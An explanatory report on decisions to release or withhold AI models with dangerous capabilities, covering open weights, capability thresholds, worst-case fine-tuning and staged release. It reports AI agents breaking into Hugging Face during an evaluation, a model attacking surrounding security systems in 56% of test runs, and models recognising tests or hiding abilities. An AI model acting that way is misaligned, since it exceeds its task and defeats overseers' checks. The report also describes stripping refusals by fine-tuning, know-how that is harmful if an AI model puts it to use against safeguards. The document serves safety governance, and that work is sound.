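# When to reconsider releasing an AI model that shows dangerous capabilities in testing

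## Open weights, safety tests and the meaning of release

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can use or adapt for many tasks. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. The general ability that makes them useful can also help someone break into a computer network or grow a dangerous pathogen, so many developers test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. If the results are worrying, the developer has to choose between going ahead, limiting who gets the model, and waiting. The stakes depend on the kind of release, because a company can correct a mistake after release if it runs the model on its own servers, but mostly can't if it has let the public download the model.

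### Weights and fine-tuning

A foundation model contains billions of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's software gives the model a piece of text, checks its guess at the next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. By the end, the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned, and anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. The leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

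Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far fewer examples than the original training used. People use it to adapt a general model to uses such as legal drafting or to a minority language. Developers also use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or hinders harmful use, and these trained refusals are one kind. They are stored in the model's weights with everything else it has learned, so later fine-tuning can remove them. Other safeguards, such as filters that screen questions and answers, are separate programs that run alongside the model, and anyone with a private copy can leave them out.

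### What a dangerous-capability evaluation looks like

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Testers cannot let the model cause that harm, so they use stand-ins.

The usual stand-in for a real cyberattack is the capture-the-flag challenge, a contest puzzle in which players break into a deliberately flawed practice system to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 of these from professional-level competitions. In one, the model receives the address of a practice login page and a folder with the page's source code. One file reveals the username and password, and a programming error in another lets a visitor get past the one-time code. The model repeatedly runs commands and reads the output until it submits an answer. It scores 1 if the answer matches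 the flag and 0 otherwise.

Zhang and colleagues also split the puzzle into five questions, starting with which file contains the credentials and ending with what the flag is. In a sample run guided by these questions, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, answered four correctly, including the one about the flag. The run scores 1 if only the flag counts and 0.8 if all five answers count.

Biology tests often look more like an exam. For one set of items in *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), specialists planted an error in a laboratory protocol, such as a changed incubation temperature. The model reads about a failed experiment and has to name the error that would explain the failure.

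A model's overall result is normally the share of items it solves, which means little without the test conditions. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a fairly small coding model scored 25% on the 40 Cybench challenges. Meta gave the model ten 15-minute attempts at each challenge and counted one success as a pass. Much stronger systems now exist. *CT0* (2026) reports that the best went from solving under 20% of the challenges to above 80% in two years, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 27 of 33. Those runs used a subset of the challenges and allowed three attempts and about four hours of computing for each, so the 25% and 80% figures are not directly comparable. Each challenge also tends to test one skill in isolation, and Meta acknowledges that its tests did not include a realistic corporate network with defenders who respond.

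### From internal use to public download

There are several levels of access between open and closed models, and a developer keeps a different amount of control at each. The table shows what a developer can do at each level, which may be more than it does.

| Form of release | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All use by its own staff | The model and every safeguard | All use |
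| Vetted access | Who the users are, and their activity if the model stays on its servers | The model and its safeguards, on the same condition | Any partner's access, on the same condition |
| Public hosted service | Accounts, questions and answers | The model, filters and usage limits, for everybody at once | One user, one feature or the whole service |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The same, plus the examples users train on | The same, plus the rules on what users may train | The same, plus any modified copy |
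| Downloadable weights | Download counts, and whatever users choose to publish | Later versions only | Its own further distribution |

Under vetted access, the developer chooses the users, such as security firms, academic groups and government testers. If they reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer can cut them off at any time. If they receive the weights, the developer has to rely on a contract and their good faith. Testers might also be less independent if they worry that publishing unflattering results will get them left out next time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would choose the early users instead.

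Anyone can sign up to use a model on a public hosted service, often through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the provider can identify its users, limit how much they send and block them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of such controls, includes Anthropic's usage tiers for each organisation and Google's permissions for each project. The provider can read a request for computer code, but it cannot monitor the code wherever the customer runs it.

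Hosted fine-tuning goes a step further by letting customers send in their own training examples, which the provider uses to train a modified copy that stays on its servers. Customers can use this to override a model's refusals, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists detecting disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem. The paper also suggests that a developer planning to publish the weights could first offer hosted fine-tuning with no restrictions on the training data, and watch what people try to turn the model into while the developer can still change its plans.

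The last step produces an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Most such models come without the training data or training code, and some carry licences that restrict their use, although the press often calls them "open source". A licence gives the developer grounds for a complaint against a user it can find, but doesn't let it see what that user is doing with the model.

Developers do not always choose when a model's weights become public. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights afterwards. Someone leaked them 12 days into the hosted stage, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Any release short of publishing the weights therefore depends on how well the developer guards them.

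### Why publishing weights is a one-way step

Two OpenAI models illustrate the difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosted. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads of the model a month from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version and asked everyone to switch, but it could not have forced them to.

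When a site such as Hugging Face removes a model, many casual users with bad intentions will give up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal as a significant barrier, but a determined person needs only one surviving copy on another site or a private disk.

Hardware also limits who can run a downloaded model. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, took at least eight specialised chips at a cost of about $200,000. But the developer has no control over whether people get around this limit by renting the chips, compressing the model to run on fewer of them, or using small models trained to imitate the larger one, which can run on a personal computer.

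A developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back once they are public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as one of the defining features of the subject. Waiting keeps both options available, but forgoes whatever good the open model would have done in the meantime. A developer who publishes the weights is relying on the tests to have caught everything that matters, including abilities that nobody has yet learned to draw out of the model. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised a model's performance significantly above the advertised level.

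### What openness is good for

Delaying a release can mean forgoing considerable benefits. Tse and colleagues give one of the fuller accounts of these benefits in their framework, written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Z.AI publishes weights itself, so it has an interest in the matter, but most of the benefits listed also appear in sources without that interest.

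Outsiders with a model's weights can check the developer's claims against the model's behaviour and attack it with the same tools a real adversary would use, although they may still miss flaws. Scientists who study how a model works internally also often need the weights, which users of a hosted service do not get. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, independent groups were able to do safety research on a system near the frontier. Reproducing a model's training would require the data and code as well as the weights.

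Open weights also help protect privacy, because a hospital can run the model on its own machines and never send a patient's record to another company. The hospital can also keep the version it has tested, whereas a hosted model can change without notice. Openness helps competition, because a new firm can build on existing weights without paying for a training run, and its customers depend less on a handful of providers. It also lets people adapt models to local needs, such as languages and professions that the large companies have little commercial reason to serve.

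A more limited release preserves some of these benefits. Vetted researchers can do much of the scrutiny and some of the research before the public has the weights. But privacy on one's own machines and adaptation by people unknown to the developer require a copy the developer does not control, and that lack of control makes the release irreversible. The public's loss also depends on what people can already download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests, so withholding one more model deprives the public only of its improvements over the last one released, not of all the benefits above.

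### GPT-2, 2019

The first prominent attempt to manage this trade-off came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by today's standards. The company declined to publish the model because it was worried about fake news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the decision as an experiment, says the company was not sure it was right, and acknowledges that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model.

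In 2019 OpenAI immediately published a small version with about 120 million weights, followed by one with about 350 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It called this staged release. The stages differed mainly in model size. Publishing each version's weights was as final as any other release of weights, and OpenAI held back only the larger versions from the public. Meanwhile, it shared larger versions with partners, and four research organisations studied the full model before its release. The term "staged release" now more often means starting with a few vetted users and widening access in steps. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model this way, giving security partners access first and publishing the weights last.

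The reception was mixed. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the response of academic language researchers as largely negative, with some suspecting a bid for publicity. In comments to MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni applauded the intent but questioned whether the fanfare was warranted. Etzioni then headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which staged the release of a similar model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a full-size version. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy had announced that he would publish one in defiance of the company.

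When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported its findings from the previous nine months. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to proceed. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce extremist propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company judged too unreliable to use alone. The company said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but could not be aware of every threat.

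OpenAI had concluded by then that coordination between developers was difficult but possible, and that staged release with partner access would be a foundation of responsible publication. The evidence for the second conclusion is weak, because we would also expect a quiet nine months if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous. The episode shows how much depended on one company's judgment. OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed but did not publish a threshold for any of them above which it would have withheld the full model. The groups that had copied the model were free to do as they liked.

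Seven years later, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, still found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. A developer that gets a bad test result, or a government that hears of one, needs to know which results should count as alarming, who has the authority to act on them, and what anyone can enforce before and after the weights become public.

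## Which test results count as alarming

Whether a test score is alarming depends on who can use the model and how closely the test resembles real conditions. A model that solves 80% of a set of hacking puzzles might be a good assistant for a security team or a serious danger. Developers therefore try to decide in advance which results would make them change their plans. Most use a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must take a stated action, such as adding safeguards or postponing release. Nine of the twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025 used such thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

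### From a score to a trigger

The reasoning begins with a threat scenario, which describes who causes the harm and by what route. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers often describe the attacker too vaguely, which makes their results hard to interpret. If a trained virologist gets useful help from a model, that is weak evidence about what a novice could do with it. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker before they test, much as medical researchers register the plan of a trial. The paper proposes six attributes for this: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

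The developer then looks for the ability that this attacker needs but lacks. For a known pathogen, the recipe may already be public, so the missing ability may be working out why an experiment failed. The developer uses a test as a proxy for that ability, such as the LABBench2 questions in which specialists planted an error in a laboratory protocol. The threshold is the level at which the developer thinks the model could make up for what the attacker lacks. The developer treats results somewhat below that level as alarming, because the test may underestimate the model and the model may improve before the next test.

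OpenAI publicly went through most of these steps when it assessed its Astra model in the summer of 2026. The scenario was an attack on well-protected critical systems. The limiting ability was finding "zero-days", flaws unknown to a program's maintainers, and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so the company built a new set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and built an attack that ran commands on the host computer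 as soon as the browser opened a file.

OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, although no test score had passed a numerical cutoff. The threshold is a written description of models that can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and OpenAI judged that the results taken together fitted it. Most developers also define their thresholds with descriptions, though METR names xAI and Magic as exceptions that rely heavily on benchmark scores. Outsiders can check a numerical cutoff more easily, but a benchmark stops being informative once models reach 100%. A description stays useful for longer but leaves more room to argue about words like "many" and "hardened".

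The safety margin is probably the weakest part of a standard for alarming test results. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, included a margin meant to cover a sixfold scaling-up of a model. In the published history of that policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it did not design its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. The company relied instead on observation and rough estimates, which it thought acceptable as long as abilities grew smoothly with scale.

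### Thresholds on capability and thresholds on risk

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a risk threshold concerns how much harm is likely to follow from releasing it in a particular way. As a simplification, the expected extra harm from a release is the number of people who try to misuse the model, times how much it raises each person's chance of success, times the damage a success would do. Capability mostly affects the chance of success. Safeguards and the form of release affect how many people get the dangerous help.

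The case for using risk is that everybody cares about harm. A model that could help build a weapon is much less dangerous when only forty vetted biologists can use it than when anyone can download it. A threshold based only on ability would be the same in both cases, so if the developer sets it low enough to prevent a dangerous public release, it will also block harmless research access.

Testers can measure capability before release, though imperfectly. Risk is harder to estimate because nobody has good figures for how many people would attempt a biological attack, and catastrophes are too rare to provide them. A developer that wants to release a model can nearly always find an assumption that lowers the estimated risk, but it is harder to argue away a working exploit. A sensible compromise is to choose the threshold by reasoning about risk, then test whether the model's capabilities reach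 it. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds roughly this way, by analysing the main routes to severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, signatories should likewise define their risk tiers by capability and may add risk estimates.

A model can cross one of the two kinds of threshold without crossing the other. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's August 2026 account of the risks from AI that speeds up AI research, using extensive access to non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both findings can be right, because an early warning is meant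 to come while the risk is still low, but a developer that looked only at the risk estimate would have had no reason to act.

Anthropic itself has moved towards judging risk. Its older policy paired each capability threshold with a required standard of safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps capability thresholds, but recommends that a developer which reaches one make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm remains unlikely. The company concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. In GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, AI governance researchers preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep, but worried that other companies would treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

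The case for a firm capability threshold seems stronger for open weights, because the developer cannot correct an underestimate of the risk after release.

### How the companies word their thresholds

Anthropic's current wording comes from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the latest in December. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, but OpenAI still applied it to Astra in September. The Google DeepMind and Meta wordings are the ones METR collected in December 2025, and either company may have revised its wording since.

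The table compares each company's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind's also covers radiological and nuclear ones.

| Company | Who gets the help | What the model enables | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Obtaining and using weapons that could do catastrophic damage | No stated baseline |
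| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Complex laboratory work towards known, medium-impact weapons | Whatever else could enable the same scenario |

A model could cross one company's threshold and not another's, even though the wordings are similar. OpenAI's threshold covers creating a weapon, while Anthropic's also requires help with using it. Google DeepMind's is close to a risk threshold because it depends on expected harm. The largest difference is in the baselines. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model that only matched existing tools would probably not cross its threshold. The same model could cross OpenAI's, which uses a 2021 baseline, from before chatbots were in common use. A fixed baseline also keeps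 the threshold from rising as new models are released and become part of the comparison.

The thresholds above these concern new weapons. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that can complete the whole engineering process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. Anthropic's threshold covers a model that could help a well-funded team do without one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026.

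Of the four companies, OpenAI has published the most detailed wording on cyberattacks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, quotes the High threshold, which a model reaches if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. A model reaches Critical if it can produce zero-day exploits on the scale described above, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Google DeepMind and Meta both had cyber categories in December 2025. Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no row for cyber, although according to Zhang the company kept its Mythos model from public release over cyber concerns. The missing row therefore does not prove a lack of caution, but it means outsiders cannot check such a decision against a threshold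 in that table.

Loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's intentions and people cannot stop or correct them, is harder to test for. Anthropic has one threshold for systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A model meets another threshold, for automated research, if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly the main cause.

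Anthropic explains doubling with an example. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, they make a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. OpenAI's High threshold for "AI self-improvement" is much lower. A model reaches it when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to the researchers' 2024 baseline. Google DeepMind has separate thresholds for misalignment and for machine-learning research. Meta's policy covered neither in December 2025.

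The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2026, sets red lines and yellow lines. Tse and colleagues explain that the red lines mark unacceptable outcomes and the yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger safety measures. The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, which makes the framework broader than Meta's policy and, on manipulation, broader than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. A yellow line resembles OpenAI's High level. OpenAI's Critical level is less like a red line, since OpenAI may release a Critical model once it judges the safeguards sufficient, as it did with Astra.

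### Why open weights call for a lower threshold

The companies' thresholds mostly trigger measures that work only if the developer controls the model. For a model that crosses its lower biology threshold, Anthropic recommends limits on the model's behaviour that are hard to get around, quick action against abusers, and precautions against theft of the weights. A developer can hardly meet that standard while offering the weights to everybody, so if it took the standard seriously, crossing the threshold would rule out an open release.

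Tse and colleagues wrote their November 2026 framework for open-weight models to deal with this problem. They ask developers to weigh four factors:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people run the model, including what oversight exists there.
- **Threat source:** whoever or whatever could set off the harm, from a malicious user to a fault in the model.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without additional safeguards, especially any ability that decides whether an attack is possible.
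- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because companies that make DNA check their orders.

The environment, the threat source and the capability determine how much danger a release creates. A model crosses the threshold when that danger is greater than a society is resilient enough to absorb.

The framework divides the people who might misuse a model into four tiers. Ordinary users run it unmodified and copy published tricks for getting around refusals. Skilled developers can fine-tune it on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build other software around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's. A hosted service can try to keep some of these people out, but an open release reaches all of them, and they can build on each other's work. A developer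 that tests only what a novice could do to the model would miss the risk that a professional team strips out the safeguards and publishes the result for ordinary users to download.

An open release puts the dangerous ability within reach of more people, without filters or account checks, and fine-tuning can add to it. A score that would be tolerable for a hosted model can therefore be too high for an open-weight one. I find it hard to dispute that the threshold should be lower for open-weight models, but a developer should not count the same danger twice. If the developer has already run a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which it retrains its own model as an attacker would, the score includes the gain from modification. Any further lowering of the threshold should then reflect only the wider access and the missing controls.

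The developer judges which of three zones the model falls into. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone maliciously modifies the model, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with restrictions, such as limiting access to vetted researchers or offering a hosted service, and the developer does not publish the weights for now while it considers an open release. Hosted and open releases differ most in this zone, because a hosted model can be offered to the public with identity checks and filters, which stop working once the weights are public. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again.

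The framework contains no numerical threshold. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of the four factors, so two developers with identical test results could choose different zones, and an outsider would struggle to show that either was wrong. The threshold can also depend on the resilience of the society that receives the model, but open weights reach every country on the same day, and the framework does not settle which countries should be the standard. For a threat that crosses borders, such as an epidemic, the safest reading would use the least prepared countries.

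### Should loss of control count?

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. Their decision has some merit. Anthropic expects the near-term danger of sabotage to lie mostly inside the large AI companies, where models could influence how their successors are trained. Keeping the weights private doesn't reduce that danger, and open weights help outside researchers study misaligned behaviour.

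Still, the reason is weaker than it looks. By the framework's own account, developers cannot see what people do with open weights, so we should not expect evidence of this kind to accumulate even if the problem is real. The features that make misuse worse also seem relevant here, since fine-tuning can accidentally erode a model's safety training and nobody can shut down every copy of a model that misbehaves.

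A 2026 incident at OpenAI offers some indirect evidence. During a cyber evaluation, the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public service at the time would have prevented this. It then built a test from the evaluation's hardest tasks, which tempted models to attack surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Better training may therefore solve much of the problem, and a downloaded model would keep that training unless someone altered it. But a model like Sol would be considerably more dangerous without its outer safeguards, and anyone who downloads a model can run it without them.

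The reason also doesn't fit the decision. Whether openness adds to a risk matters when choosing between a hosted and an open release, but a developer deciding whether to release at all needs to know the total risk. The framework partly accounts for this by including the loss-of-control red lines from Framework 2.0 in its red zone. Developers using the framework should test for loss of control in any case, since they can't otherwise tell whether a model has crossed those lines.

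### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 questions about failed laboratory work, and it gets 60% right. (These figures are made up.) The developer's experts decided beforehand that a model scoring 75% would give a novice serious help. With 200 questions, chance could move the score by about 7 points either way, so the true score might be as high as 67%. Because that is still below 75%, and the developer plans to host the model without offering fine-tuning, the model passes.

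Now suppose the developer wants to publish the weights. Experience with similar models suggests that a capable team could add 12 points by fine-tuning. The upper estimate is then 60 + 7 + 12 = 79%, so the model fails. A raw score should therefore count as alarming from 68% for the hosted model and from 56% for the open-weight one.

A risk threshold can give the same split without any fine-tuning. Suppose 500 people a year would try to use the model to start an outbreak, and its help gives each of them an extra 1 in 50,000 chance of succeeding. That adds up to about a 1% chance of an outbreak each year. If filters and account checks stop 95% of these people, the risk from the hosted model is 0.05%. A developer with a limit of 0.1% could host the model but not publish it.

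The second method's weakness is that its result depends on how many people would try. If only 20 would, the open release carries a risk of 0.04% and also passes. Nobody knows whether 20 or 500 is closer, and I would be reluctant to base an irreversible decision on that number. The 75% in the first method is also a judgement, but experts can improve it by watching what novices achieve with models of different strengths.

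### Jumps, doubts and models that recognise tests

Real results are often less clear. In early August 2026, a few days of testing showed that Astra was much better at coding and cybersecurity than its predecessors, all of which OpenAI had rated High or below. OpenAI decided one night that it could not rule out the Critical level, and published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and arranged further tests. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

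A sudden jump in a test score is a reason to pause and investigate, even when the score stays under the threshold. Safety margins depend on ability growing at a roughly predictable rate, and a jump is evidence that it has not. The jump might be an artefact, for instance if the test questions leaked into the training data, but the developer needs to find that out before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its assessment of misalignment.

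OpenAI's decision to act on "cannot rule out" also shifted the burden of proof. If the rule had required confirmation that Astra had crossed the threshold, its development could have continued as before while the testers worked. Acting on doubt will cause some unnecessary delays, because models near a threshold will constantly produce doubtful results. Testing cannot simply remove the doubt. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

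Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It determined that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly stronger than the previous one. According to Zhang, Anthropic also could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

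Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that by November Anthropic had told US securities regulators it had met its threshold for faster AI progress. The company based this on what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". One day earlier, it had published its view that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it said this was uncertain. A forecast is a reasonable trigger for building safeguards because it can give a developer time to prepare, but it is less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model.

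An inconclusive result should carry more weight when the developer can do less about it after release. OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, two days after announcing that it was Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions, which the company could keep monitoring and adjusting. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses that ability, so failing to rule out a dangerous capability should be enough reason to hold the release.

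Low scores are less trustworthy when a model recognises tests, since it might hide an ability or behave well only because it has worked out that it is being checked. High scores are less affected, because a model cannot easily fake a working exploit. Tse and colleagues note that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If testers see signs that a model recognises tests, they should treat a reassuring result as inconclusive and try again with tasks that look more like ordinary work. Anthropic lists as another limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

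Even a sound result applies only to the model the developer tested and the form of release it planned at the time. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or the form of release changes materially. A developer that has hosted a model without trouble for six months would therefore have to test it again before letting anyone download it.

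## Testing what the weights could do after modification

Developers of open-weight models normally test the version they are about to publish. Other people will retrain that version, merge it with other models or compress it, and many will publish the result as a derivative model. Online repositories hold millions of models, and a large share descend from a fairly small number of original releases, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tying access to capability. Nobody has to evaluate a derivative before people use it, so a model can pass its tests and still have derivatives that would fail them.

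Tse and colleagues conclude that a company hosting a model can fairly test the whole system its users will meet, including refusals and monitoring, but that a company should measure what a skilled, well-funded user could get out of the model through fine-tuning if it publishes the weights.

Tests of the released version can be badly misleading, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the finished model scored 0 because it declined to answer. A copy OpenAI retrained scored above the company's estimate for human experts, about 20%. Wallace and colleagues note that developers of earlier open models had estimated harm from refusal rates, and refusals are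 among the easiest things for a user to remove.

A worst-case fine-tuning test has two stages. In the first, the developer trains away the model's refusals, which reveals what it can already do. In the second, the developer trains the model to get better at the dangerous work, gives it tools such as a web browser, and runs the usual dangerous-capability evaluations on the result. The score shows only what one team achieved in the time it had, and a better team might reach a higher score.

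### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published a detailed account of such a test in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, and who could collect specialist data. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could add substantially to its training. The team simulated the attacker using OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good grade.

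The team worked on biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework also tracks AI self-improvement, but the team thought gpt-oss was too far below the "High" threshold in that category to reach it with some extra training.

For comparison, the team chose three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. The open models helped show whether gpt-oss would add anything to what people could already download. The comparison with o3 mattered more for the threshold, because OpenAI had already rated o3 below High.

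In the first stage, the refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. In the second, the team trained the biology version to search the web and answer specialist questions. In early trials, the model trailed experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had o3 insert errors into existing protocols and used these as extra training data. The table compares the retrained model's scores with the human scores OpenAI used as baselines.

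| Biology test | What the model has to do | Human yardstick | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Answer questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that people seldom write down | 80% | Below |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published protocol | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished protocol from an expert's own laboratory work | 36.4% | Below |

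Some of these baselines are harder to beat than others. The 80% baseline for tacit knowledge is the score of a group of experts when their most common answer to each question is counted. The models did beat 63%, the score of a single expert at the 80th percentile. On ProtocolQA, they scored below even the median expert's 42%, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

Compared with o3, the retrained model was one point better on tacit knowledge and worse on the other three tests. In the model card, however, o3 also leads on tacit knowledge, and Zhang reports that gpt-oss trailed by 1.2 points there. The paper's results are for a near-final copy and the card's are for the released version, which may explain the difference, and a gap of about a point means little when some margins of error are several points wide. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks,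 ran four further tests, on which the retrained model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a web browser. OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models, so its results probably understate what they could do.

The cybersecurity version practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, and the team kept professional-level challenges for the final test. Training raised its score on these by less than the margin of error, leaving it three points below o3's. The team also tested models on five simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. No model, including o3, completed any of them without help.

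Wallace and colleagues suggest several reasons why the extra training did so little. The original model never refused these tasks, so there was no hidden ability to unlock. It rarely used the web browser, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking. It mismanaged its time, used its tools badly and abandoned promising approaches too early. Other methods of improving its performance added four points at most. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker searching through code on a private machine, but they would attract attention on a live system.

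OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either domain. This conclusion and the comparison with other open models contributed to the decision to publish.

### What the reviewers criticised

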